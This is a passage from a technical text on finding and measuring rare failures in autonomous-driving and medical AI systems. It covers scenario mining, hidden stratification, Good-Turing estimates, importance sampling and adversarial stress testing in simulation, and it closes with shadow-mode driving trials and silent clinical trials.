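A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can replace some of the rules. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one to search recordings that engineers at Motional, a developer of driverless cars, had already filtered. The model rated the difficulty of 30-second front-camera clips from 1 to 10, and human experts checked every clip that scored 5 or more. They confirmed 81.72% of these as valid rare scenarios, and the final set contains 20,000 clips. The confirmation rate is much higher than Waymo's 30%, but the two teams started from different recordings and used different criteria, so the comparison doesn't show which search is better, and neither rate measures how many rare scenarios the search missed.

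Huang and colleagues also kept a clip only if the unusual event changed how the vehicle drove, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This filter removes many harmless oddities, such as a strange object on the pavement, but probably also some of the most important cases, in which the vehicle should have reacted and didn't. Dietterich describes a related gap, in which a pedestrian jumps out of a car's way and the car records that it kept the required two metres of separation. To recognise this as a near miss, the software would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put. Dietterich suggests this problem as a topic for a doctoral thesis.

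Engineers can also search recorded drives for events they describe in words. *RefAV* has 10,000 such descriptions for 1,000 drives. In the best-performing method it introduces, a language model turns a description into a short program made from prewritten functions such as "turning" or "changing lanes". The program then runs on the recorded paths of nearby vehicles and people. On a 100-point scale that rewards finding the right objects at the right times, the method scored 64.8 with human-checked paths and 50.1 with the best automatically generated ones. It failed on descriptions of weather and lighting because it had no functions for them.

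Later systems added image models for such details. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* that the top three teams in a 2026 contest reached a balanced accuracy of 76% to 81% at deciding whether a drive contained the described event. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on drives with the event and drives without it, so guessing would score 50%. The programs' common mistakes included reversing a relationship, such as confusing a car behind a bicycle with a bicycle behind a car, and setting limits so strict that nothing qualified.

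A search that is 80% accurate is less useful for rare events than it sounds. Suppose 100 clips in a million contain the event, and the search classifies 80% of clips correctly whether or not they contain it. It finds 80 of the 100 but also returns about 200,000 clips without the event. People or a slower model would have to review about 2,500 false alarms for each real case.

All these searches need someone to say what to look for, or at least to recognise it as unusual. Another approach is to measure rarity in the data. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) used this approach in part to build a set of 1,000 nine-second scenarios. It ranked conditions by their frequency in nuScenes, an older public dataset, and treated those outside the most common 80% as rare. Daylight accounted for 88% of scenarios, so night driving counted as rare. That label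 is reasonable for a model trained on such data, even though night driving is ordinary for people.

Counting rare objects can miss unusual combinations of common ones. The method in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) scores each image by adding up the rarity of its objects, with a correction for crowded scenes. The road worker holding a stop sign would probably score low, because people, poles and stop signs are all common. To find that scene, the method would have to count combinations or relationships, and there are far more of those than objects.

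### Subgroups hidden by a good average

With the methods so far, developers look for unusual situations without testing whether the model fails in them. Once they have a trained model and a labelled test set, they can instead start from the model's errors and look for groups of inputs where errors are common.

Medical researchers call one version of this problem hidden stratification. A label such as "tumour" covers several subtypes, and a model can do badly on one of them with little effect on its average performance. Suppose a test set has 950 tumours of a common type and 50 of a rare, aggressive type. A model that detects 98% of the common type and 50% of the rare type finds 956 of the 1,000, so its developers can truthfully report a 95.6% detection rate.

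In the best-known study, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues examined a model that looked for pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around a lung and can make it collapse. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than one without it. It was 0.87 overall and 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors use to treat the condition, but only 0.77 for those without one. The model was therefore worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe a model from the late 2010s.

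Oakden-Rayner and her co-authors describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the subtypes in advance and label the test set by subtype, which is thorough but expensive and limited to the subtypes they think of. Someone can look for a pattern in the model's errors, which works if the pattern is visible and there are many errors. An algorithm can also cluster the images by the model's internal representation of them. Developers then compare error rates between clusters, and a specialist examines those with the highest rates.

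*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), a more recent study, supports the third approach. Bissoto and colleagues applied automatic grouping to chest X-rays and images of skin lesions, which exposed larger differences in performance than the usual comparison by recorded details such as the patient's sex. Automatic grouping is useful because hospitals often don't record the feature that causes these differences.

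Automatic grouping can also suggest weaknesses that a model doesn't have. If a model has a 5% error rate everywhere and developers divide 4,000 test images into 200 clusters of 20, about three clusters will have an error rate of 20% or more by chance alone. Developers should collect new images of the suspected kind and test the model again before concluding that a weakness is real. Clustering also cannot reveal failures on subtypes that are absent from the test set.

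### Generated scenarios

Developers can create some of the situations they haven't recorded. Dietterich describes AdvSim, which takes a recorded drive and alters the movements of one or more nearby vehicles. It simulates what the car's lidar would have detected, runs the driving system, and repeats this to find the change that causes the worst result, such as a collision. In the experiments he reports, the altered movements increased collisions by 376%. After the developers retrained the system on the original data and the new cases, the collision rate fell to 17.7%.

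Those percentages are not estimates of crash rates on the road, because the method deliberately looks for trouble. They show that a system can do well on recorded traffic and still fail when another driver behaves slightly differently. The search also covers only what the developers allow it to change. AdvSim alters the movements of vehicles, so it would not invent a new kind of vehicle or a painted bus. (The next section covers search inside a simulator in more detail.)

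Dietterich also proposes looking for gaps between training examples. A program would search between two similar examples for the point where the model's output departs furthest from a straight line between its outputs for the two. Developers would obtain the correct answer for that point and retrain the model. For driving, the program would have to blend descriptions of the scene, such as speeds and positions, because blending two photographs doesn't usually produce a possible scene. The method might reveal strange behaviour between known cases, but not beyond them.

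### Estimating what has not been found

Suppose that a team has logged 10,000 surprises and sorted them into kinds, and that 300 of the kinds occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next surprise will be of an unseen kind is

f₁ / n = 300 / 10,000 = 3%

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the total number of surprises. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the idea while working on codes at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), biologists now use estimates of this sort to decide how many more genomes they need to sequence.

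The team can use the kinds of surprise seen only once to estimate how likely the next surprise is to be of a new kind. Suppose the team logs one more surprise, for a total of 10,001. The last surprise is of a new kind exactly when its kind appears only once in the whole log. If the surprises are independent and come from the same distribution, any of the 10,001 is equally likely to have come last, so the probability that the last one is new equals the expected share of entries whose kind appears once. A single entry hardly changes that share, so the team can estimate it from the 300 in 10,000 it already has.

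The same result follows from a formula. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected probability of all the kinds missing from the log is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

and the expected value of f₁/n is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, which is almost 1 for rare kinds. On average, the estimate is too high by less than 1/n, but the error in a particular log can be larger. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error is at most about 0.62/n for any distribution. For 10,000 surprises, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points.

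The estimate can help a team find out whether it faces a heavy tail. The two cars in the earlier example each have one surprise per 1,000 miles, the first from ten kinds and the second from a million. After 100,000 miles, each has had about 100 surprises. The first car has probably encountered every kind about ten times, so f₁ is zero and the estimate is 0%. The second has probably never encountered the same kind twice, so the estimate is 100%. A team that has sorted the surprises into kinds can therefore easily tell the cars apart.

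A small percentage can still mean many new events. If a surprise occurs once every 1,000 miles and 3% of surprises are of unseen kinds, a fleet that drives a million miles a day will have about 30 such events a day.

The calculation assumes that future exposure resembles past exposure. If the 10,000 surprises come from Phoenix in summer, the 3% does not apply to Boston in winter. The surprises must also be roughly independent. If forty cars encounter the same parade, the team should count it once, because forty entries would make the log look more complete than it is. The log contains only surprises that people or triggers flagged, so the estimate leaves out any kind they never flag.

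The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides surprises into kinds. An emu on the road counts as a new kind if each species is separate, but not if the team already has a single kind for all animals. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using recordings from motion sensors worn on the body. Grouping the recordings by activity gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement raised this to 78, and a larger share of the data then fell into states with too few examples. The team should judge which differences matter to the system before it sees the estimate.

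Pal and colleagues also report that about 95% of operation falls into states with fewer than five examples, both for finely divided sensor recordings and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis. They take the similarity of the two figures as evidence that poor coverage is a general problem in machine learning. It may be, but a small sample divided into many groups tends to give a high figure in any field. They also calculated the 95% from observed frequencies, which give unseen states a probability of zero, rather than from the Good-Turing estimate.

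Finally, the 3% is a total for all unseen kinds. It doesn't show how many there are, how likely any one of them is, or how much harm they would do. A team that finds 3% of its surprises are new might reasonably release a system that sorts parcels, but not one that drives children to school.

### Measuring how well a scenario set matches real use

Developers sometimes quote the number of scenarios their system has passed, but this number doesn't measure how varied the scenarios were or how often each occurs in use. A million scenarios could be a million slightly different cut-ins on a dry motorway. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) treats an operating domain as a probability distribution over scenarios, not just a set of them. Under this definition, the same streets are a different domain in winter and summer, even if every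 type of weather can occur in both.

Representativeness is the degree to which the mix of scenarios in a test suite matches the mix in real use. One measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ |πₖ − θₖ|

where πₖ is the share of the suite in category k and θₖ is the share of real operation. It runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Suppose that real driving is 90% dry, 8% wet and 2% snowy, and that a suite is 50% dry, 30% wet and 20% snowy. Then D is half of 0.40 + 0.22 + 0.18, or 0.40.

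A large distance between the suite and real driving isn't necessarily a fault, because a suite for finding failures should contain a higher share of snowy scenarios. But developers then have to weight the results by real exposure before they estimate a failure rate. If the car fails in 0.1% of dry scenarios, 1% of wet ones and 10% of snowy ones, it fails in 2.35% of this suite, but the weighted rate is 0.37%.

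Developers know the exact mix of scenario categories in their test suite but must estimate the mix on the road. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) account for this uncertainty. They combine observed counts with a prior estimate of how common each category is, based on sources such as weather records and traffic surveys. Because nobody knows precisely how much weight the prior deserves, they repeat the calculation for a range of weights and report an interval for D. A wide interval means the developers need more data from the road.

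Their example has five two-way factors, such as highway or urban and day or night, which make 32 categories. For 1,600 artificial scenarios, D comes out between 0.0011 and 0.0045, where a value near zero indicates a close match. The calculation appears to use the suite's own counts as the observations of real driving. The prior carries the weight of only 5 to 20 observations against those 1,600, so D was bound to be close to zero. The example shows how the arithmetic works but isn't evidence that a real suite would match real roads. The authors warn that a suite and an estimate of road conditions often come from the same limited data, which can hide their shared biases.

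A suite can be incomplete even if the correct distance, D, is near zero. The 32 categories do not include roadworks, so a suite with no roadworks could still match perfectly. A listed category also has little effect on D if it is rare. If flooded roads make up 0.1% of driving and the suite omits them but is otherwise in proportion, D is only 0.001.

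## Testing rare situations in simulation and on test tracks

Developers test most of the dangerous scenarios in a simulator and repeat some on a test track, because they can't wait for a child to step out from behind a parked van on a public road to find out whether their car will stop. A simulator can help engineers find failures to repair and estimate how often failures would occur in use, but people often confuse these two tasks. A program that searches for crashes and finds 500 in a day has not measured a crash rate, because its search favors conditions that cause crashes.

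### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system could fail. A search program controls whatever is uncertain in the simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements or the noise in a sensor, while the driving system responds as usual. The program earns a reward if the car crashes and loses points for each improbable choice it makes. Over many runs, it learns to cause a crash through the least improbable series of choices. Among all the series a₁, a₂, a₃, … that end in a crash, it looks for the one with the highest value of

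log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + log p(a₃) + …

where p(aₜ) is the probability of that choice in real traffic, given what has happened so far. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest sum belongs to the most probable path.

Suppose a pedestrian can cause a crash in two ways. She can sprint into the road, which happens in one crossing in 100,000, or drift slightly towards the car three times in a row, each with a probability of one in ten. The sum of the log probabilities (natural logarithms) is −11.5 for the sprint and −6.9 for the drift, so the program should report the drift, the more likely of the two.

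Without a penalty for improbable choices, a search for crashes may produce ones that are hard to interpret. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to make a simulated car crash by controlling the eight nearest vehicles. In one crash, the car swerved to avoid a vehicle cutting in and hit another in the next lane. In a second crash, three vehicles boxed the car in. Before engineers spend time on the second crash, they need to know how often three drivers would do that. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who test driving systems. An engineering manager in Belgium told them that critical scenarios from optimisation or AI can be unrealistic.

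A search can also keep finding versions of the same crash. To avoid this, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, trained a set of adversaries that could learn different ways of causing trouble for the car. They then grouped the results automatically, so that each group might point to a different weakness in the car.

Even a search that finds the most likely path to a crash doesn't give the crash rate, which also includes every less likely path. If the most likely path has a probability of one in 10 million, a million other paths with a probability of one in a trillion each would together contribute ten times as much. A search that finds no crash also doesn't prove that none is possible.

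### Estimating how often failures occur

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to make simulated traffic behave like real traffic and count the crashes. If the probability of a crash in each run is μ, the relative standard error after n runs is about

1/√(nμ)

For a relative error of 10%, nμ must be 100, so the team needs to see about 100 crashes. If a crash occurs once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs.

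Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of simulated runs needed to estimate a crash rate. Engineers simulate rare events more often than they occur, then weight the results to recover the true frequency. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one real journey in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 1% of those cases. The true rate of such crashes is one in a million. If the engineers make the vehicle ahead brake hard in half of all runs, the car crashes in 0.5% of them. Hard braking is now 5,000 times as common as in reality, so the engineers weight each crash by 1/5,000, which gives one in a million again.

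For the general formula, let p(x) be the probability of run x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. Let f(x) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. Then

μ = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The second sum is an average over the altered simulation, so engineers can estimate it from n altered runs:

μ ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

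The only change to the first sum was to multiply and divide by q(x). This works if q(x) is greater than zero for every run that could really happen and end in a crash.

The saving is greatest when every crash has the same weight. Suppose that μ is one in a million and that the altered simulation produces a crash in a tenth of its runs. The weight is then 10⁻⁶/0.1, or 10⁻⁵. Each run contributes 10⁻⁵ with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so the variance of its contribution is

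0.1 × 0.9 × (10⁻⁵)² = 9 × 10⁻¹²

The variance is 9 times the square of the mean, so the relative standard error after n runs is 3/√n. It falls to 10% after 900 runs, compared with 100 million for plain simulation.

This 10% error is one standard error, so the estimate would quite often be off by more. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple bound on the number of runs needed to come within a given distance of the true value at a given confidence. Under this bound, coming within 10% with 95% confidence takes 2 billion plain runs or 18,000 altered ones. The bound is conservative, but the ratio between the two methods is the same.

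In practice the weights vary, which raises the number of runs. If crashes occur in a fraction r of runs, and the standard deviation of their weights is c times the mean weight, a 10% error requires

n = 100 × [(1 + c²)/r − 1]

If r is still 0.1 and c is 3, this comes to 9,900 runs, eleven times as many as before. So producing more crashes is not enough to make an estimate precise.

Long scenarios make the problem worse. The weight of a run is the product of one probability ratio for each decision the engineers altered. If the mean square of each ratio is 1.1 and the decisions are independent, the mean square of the product after 100 decisions is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Liu and Feng say this kind of growth is why most importance-sampling methods for automated vehicles had worked only for short scenarios with few other road users.

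Some methods search for failures and estimate their rate at the same time. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) treat the surroundings as an adversary that gradually learns which changes lead to failure, while tracking the weights needed to correct the estimate for those changes. In a small grid world where a simulated agent failed about 4 times in 1,000, the method needed about 550 runs to reach a stable estimate, compared with about 19,300 for plain simulation. Its runs were longer, so it reduced computation only about ninefold. This failure rate is far higher than a safety engineer would accept, so the experiment is mainly a check that the method gives the right answer.

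### How an estimate can miss a whole kind of failure

Suppose a car's true crash rate is one in a million runs, with 40% of the crashes involving vehicles that cut in and 60% involving pedestrians. If engineers alter the simulation to produce many cut-ins but leave out pedestrians, their estimate will settle at 0.4 in a million. After enough runs, the error bar will be 10% of that, or 0.04 in a million, but nothing in the results will show that the estimate leaves out most of the crashes.

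The same thing can happen even if the altered simulation could in principle produce every kind of crash. Arief and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Suppose one random quantity follows the standard bell curve, and the system fails if the quantity is above 4 or below −3. Engineers know only about the upper limit, so they shift the whole curve to centre on 4. The true failure probability is about 1.4 in 1,000, nearly all of it from values below −3, but the shifted simulation produces such a value less than once in 700 billion runs. After 10,000 runs, the engineers would almost certainly report a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000, which is more than forty times too low, with a standard error of only about 2%.

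The method is still mathematically unbiased. If someone repeated the experiment often enough, an enormous weight would eventually appear and bring the average up to the correct value, but a team that runs the experiment once can't rely on that happening.

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound instead. They train a classifier on simulated runs to identify a region that contains every failure, perhaps with some safe cases, and then estimate the probability of that region. The guarantee depends on the assumption that a system that fails in one situation also fails in any more extreme one. This is plausible for physical limits, since a car that can't stop in 20 metres can't stop in 15. It is less plausible for a learned system, which might react well to a very close cut-in and badly to a moderate one.

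A cruder check is to run some unaltered simulations as well. If 3 million of these runs contain no crash of a kind that the altered simulation missed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in a million on the combined rate of such crashes. That bound is too high to confirm a very low rate, but the check would probably have exposed the error in the bell-curve example within a few thousand runs.

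Engineers often use a surrogate, a simple model of how the tested car drives, to decide what to alter. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the estimated crash rate may be too low if the real car has unsafe states that the surrogate lacks. They therefore combine several surrogates and adjust how much each one counts as results come in. They report that, in simulated overtaking, this was more efficient than testing in ordinary traffic or in traffic altered using a single surrogate. Combining surrogates reduces the risk of missing a failure, but the same failure could still be absent from all of them.

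### Dense reinforcement learning

The "curse of rarity" described earlier also makes it hard to train simulated traffic to cause crashes. Deep learning can handle scenes with many vehicles but learns badly when few of its examples are informative. Importance sampling is designed for rare events but fails when there are many variables. Feng and colleagues combined the two in dense deep reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a numerical reward for the result.

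At each step of a run, the method calculates an upper estimate of the chance that the car will crash within a short time, such as the next second. It keeps the critical steps, where a crash is possible, and removes the rest, such as long stretches of normal driving, from the training data. Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a critical moment. The method then joins the remaining steps, so the reward at the end of a run passes back only through steps that could have affected it.

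In one crash that the trained network caused, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake. Nothing critical happened for the next 2.8 seconds, or 28 steps, and then a vehicle behind changed lanes and caused the crash. The editing removes those 28 steps and joins the cut-in to the lane change in the training data, so the network can more easily learn that the first made the second possible. In this experiment, the method removed 99.3% of all steps and 80.5% of runs entirely. Training on the remaining data taught the network to cause more crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data failed.

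For estimating a crash rate, the traffic has to be realistic most of the time. Feng and his co-authors therefore let every vehicle behave as in recorded human driving, except that selected vehicles make an adversarial move at selected moments, with a probability that the network learns. The reward for a run x is

r(x) = −f(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × [p(x)/b(x)]

where q is the traffic that the network is learning to produce and b is a fixed kind of traffic that supplies the training runs. A run without a crash scores zero and a crash scores less than zero, so it might seem that the network would learn to avoid crashes. But the network can't change b, which determines how often crashes occur in training. The average reward over the training runs is

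−Σ f(x) p(x)²/q(x)

The network can improve this reward only by making crashes more likely under q, especially the kinds most likely in real traffic. The reward is the negative of the part of the estimate's variance that depends on q, so a higher reward means a more precise estimate. When the researchers used the traffic being trained to generate its own training runs, crashes became more common in training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low.

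The researchers counted how many tests each method needed before the 90% confidence interval extended no more than 30% above or below the estimate.

| Test conditions | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
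| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | about 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on Mcity's urban test track | 21 million | about 117 | about 180,000 |

In the first row, the trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as ordinary traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100. By the reasoning above, about 9,400 tests would have been enough if all the crashes had carried equal weight, but it took roughly ten times as many. The trained traffic also worked on a second simulated car without retraining, with a speed-up of about 1,000.

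For the track tests, the researchers drove a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a real road with virtual traffic. Software linked the car's position to a traffic simulator, so the car reacted to the virtual vehicles and could crash into them without damage. The speed-ups were much larger than in simulation, but the car and its software were also different, so the comparison doesn't show that track testing is inherently more efficient.

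Feng and colleagues describe their results as evidence about behaviour. The method varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but left out factors such as weather and roadworks. They call the estimates unbiased because, on average, the estimates match the results of simulating ordinary traffic. This does not show that the simulation matches conditions on real roads.

### Checking the simulator

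Op den Camp and de Gelder say that physical tests are needed both to validate simulation models and to complement them. In their view, validation must cover the models of sensors, vehicles and people, the scenario database, the assumed frequencies of events, and the dummies and measuring equipment on the test track. They do not specify how to do this validation.

Engineers can check a simulator by running the same scenario in it and on a track. Suppose a car approaches a dummy pedestrian at 50 km/h. Engineers record when it detects the dummy, when it starts to brake and where it stops, and repeat the test to measure how much the results normally vary. They decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, and they hold back some scenarios so that they don't judge the simulator only on tests they used to adjust it. If the real car stops 2 metres short of the dummy and the simulated car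 2.3 metres short, the error hardly matters. But in a harder scenario, the same 30-centimetre error could make the simulator show a near miss when the real car would hit the dummy.

Engineers check whether simulated traffic is realistic by comparing it with recordings from the road, for example in how often vehicles brake hard and how much space they leave, because track tests can't show this. Replaying a recording is a weaker test of the car, because the recorded drivers don't react when the car does something new.

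Testers interviewed by Song and colleagues said that a simulator good enough for testing how a car plans its path may be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to reproduce. Nearly all of them described testing in stages, starting with software alone, then adding the real computer hardware, and finally the whole vehicle. The early stages make it cheap to run many scenarios and easy to isolate a fault, while the later ones reveal delays and hardware failures that software simulation can't.

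All these checks are easiest for common events, and a simulator that is accurate for those may still be wrong about rare ones. In the earlier example, the estimate of one crash in a million assumed that the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one journey in 10,000. If the real figure is one in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. Simulating more runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Liu and Feng make a similar point about predicting what other road users will do: when a probability is one in a million, a small absolute error in it can be fatal.

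Simulation is still useful for very rare events because it lets engineers split them into parts they can measure. To estimate to within 10% how often the vehicle ahead brakes hard, they need about 100 examples, which takes a million recorded journeys. Measuring the crash rate directly would take 100 million. They can test how the car reacts by using a track, where they can make the vehicle ahead brake hard as often as they like. If the car got through 300 repetitions without a crash, the upper bound on the probability of a crash during hard braking would be 1%.

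This doesn't work for situations that nobody has recorded or thought of. If the simulator contains no road workers holding stop signs, p(x) is zero for every run that includes one, and no choice of q(x) can include those failures in the estimate. If engineers know about a situation but not its frequency, they can calculate the crash rate for a range of plausible frequencies and report the highest result. If even the range is a guess, it may be better to exclude the situation from the operating domain.

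### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will change. It can generate new scenes in response to what the car does, so engineers don't have to build each object and write rules for each driver by hand. One of the testers in the 2026 interviews, a senior engineer in the UK, pointed to growing investment in such models, which could bring simulation, training and testing closer together. Others mentioned 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique for reconstructing realistic scenes from images, but said materials, reflections and objects that change shape remain difficult.

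Song and colleagues see world models as a likely direction for testing and conclude that their value will depend on how faithful, controllable and reliable they are. A world model learns from the same kind of recordings as the driving system, so it has probably also seen few examples of rare events. It may produce a realistic video of a car on a flooded road but get the grip or the reflections wrong.

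World models could be very useful for finding failures, since engineers can check each one afterwards on a track or against physics. They may be less suited to estimating a failure rate, because engineers then need to know how likely each simulated event is in real traffic. A world model may not provide a probability for the scenes it generates, and if it does, someone still has to compare that probability with how often such scenes occur on the road.

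### How companies decide that they have tested enough

In a study published in July 2026, Song and colleagues interviewed nine people from nine companies in six countries, for about an hour each. Most of the companies were large vehicle manufacturers, and the interviewees had between 2 and 12 years of experience with automated driving. Seven of the nine were existing contacts of the researchers. The researchers relied on what the interviewees told them and did not inspect any company's tests. The study can therefore show what problems testers have, but not how common those problems are.

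No interviewee described a single rule for moving to the next stage of testing. Some companies compare the results with requirements set before the test campaign, and some use measures such as the share of scenarios covered. When the results are unclear, testers rely partly on experience. Two interviewees said that time and resources also affect how much testing they do. The criteria for release included avoiding collisions, passing certification tests and comparing well with human drivers. One interviewee regarded the certification scenarios as a minimum and human driving as the higher standard.

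Two interviewees also described waiting until the company has collected enough driving data and the car's behaviour stays consistent as it drives more miles. This criterion is weak if the tail is heavy, because surprises can then continue at a steady rate, nearly all of them of new kinds.

The study lists 13 problems in four groups: choosing scenarios, making simulation realistic, running tests, and deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. Problems with running tests can undermine otherwise good methods. A tester in China described occasional serious failures that the team can't reproduce under the same conditions. Another tester had trouble getting complete records from vehicles abroad, which legal limits on moving data across borders can make harder. The driving model may also behave differently after engineers compress it to run on the car's computer, so results from the original model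 may not apply to the one on the road. Companies therefore repeat the simulation tests after compression.

The interviewees had practical ways to add scenarios and make simulations more realistic, but no established method for deciding when they had enough scenarios or enough realism. They also reported no generally effective way to handle failures they can't reproduce, argue that a learned system is safe, or define "safe enough". One suggested that shared benchmarks would make systems easier to compare, since companies rarely publish comparable results or the procedures behind them.

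## Running the system without giving it control

A simulator leaves out whatever its builders did not know about, so developers also run the system on live inputs before they let it act alone. In shadow mode, which medical researchers usually call a silent trial, the system only logs what it would do, and people do the work as usual. In supervised operation, the system acts while a trained person watches and can take over. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes a major gap in the evidence on how medical AI systems perform where people will use them, which silent trials could help to fill.

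### Running a shadow trial

Developers should settle most of the details before the first input arrives.

1. They freeze the version, including settings such as the score that triggers an alert. If they update the software halfway through, the log describes two different systems.
2. They log every decision, not just the alarms, because a log of alarms contains no misses. Salako and Muhammad suggest recording the software version, the inputs needed to judge the decision later, and the conditions, such as a dry urban road by day.
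3. They write down the rule for judging decisions, which must not depend on the system's own score. For a monitor that can stop a car, the rule might be that it should intervene if continuing would bring the car within a metre of a pedestrian.
4. They compare each decision with what happened.
5. They review the disagreements between the system and the people doing the work. They also review a random sample of the agreements, because both may have missed the same cyclist.

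### Judging an action that nobody took

Suppose a shadow system would have braked for a pedestrian at the kerb, but the human driver kept going and nothing happened. The driver may have judged the situation correctly or may have been lucky, and gentle braking might have been just as acceptable. Reviewers have to look at the recording before counting the disagreement as a system error.

Predictions are easier to judge than actions. If a silent system flags a tumour, doctors who never see the flag treat the patient as usual, and a biopsy may later show whether the system was right. But if a shadow driving system would have changed lanes, no recording shows what would have happened next. Each new camera image also comes from the path the human driver chose, and this can hide errors that would build up if the system were driving. Suppose the system steers 5 centimetres too far left at each of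 ten decisions a second. In shadow mode, each decision starts from the human driver's position, so the log contains only 5-centimetre errors. If the system were in control, those errors would put it a metre off course after two seconds unless it corrected itself.

Engineers can simulate the missing outcome. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo did this after a safety operator took over from its software. The simulation used the recorded behaviour of the car and everyone around it up to the takeover, then predicted the next few seconds as if the software had stayed in control. Waymo used individual results to develop and test software changes, and aggregated them to measure performance on the road. Such a simulation can be much more realistic than an invented scenario because everything before the takeover happened. But engineers still have to model how other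 people would have reacted, and Waymo said it was still refining this modelling.

That model can affect whether an intervention counts as a false alarm, even over a few seconds. In an invented log that Salako and Muhammad use as an example, a monitor intervenes when the car is 22.4 metres from an object ahead and closing at 7.3 metres per second. If neither changes speed, they collide after 3.1 seconds. If the object is a vehicle that speeds up by 1.2 metres per second every second, they just miss. Whether the intervention prevented a crash may therefore depend on a gentle acceleration that nobody observed. The log lists it as a false alarm, but Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that such reconstructions depend on the model and may not be definitive.

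A real recording contains only one outcome, so researchers can't use it to check a model's reconstruction of a different one. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) proposes a test in the CARLA driving simulator, where researchers can run the same world again. In the first run, an event occurs, such as a car pulling out of a side street, while the test car follows its original course. In the second, the same event occurs, but the test car moves along its path with different timing. A model that has seen only the first run tries to predict the second, and researchers compare its prediction with what happened. A third run, without the event, serves as a reference. The other vehicle follows a fixed script throughout, so the test doesn't measure how well a model predicts another driver's reaction.

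In medicine, *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation as well as silent trials. Off-policy evaluation uses records of doctors' treatment choices to estimate what would have happened if a system had chosen differently. A simple version weights outcomes as importance sampling does. If doctors gave a drug to 20% of similar patients and the system would give it to all of them, the analyst counts each treated patient's outcome five times and leaves out the untreated patients. This works only if the records include the doctors' reasons for choosing the drug, and it can't evaluate a treatment that doctors never gave to such patients.

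### Silent trials in medicine

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical systems after development. Strong results on past data often did not persist on new patients or at other hospitals. Researchers also ran silent trials in different ways. A 2026 review by Tikhomirov and others, which the paper cites, likewise found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance for such trials. With so few comparable trials, nobody can say how large a drop in performance is typical.

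*The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) reports on a model that predicts whether a swollen kidney in an infant is due to an obstruction. Its area under the curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. Clinicians saw none of the predictions, so the failure did not affect their decisions.

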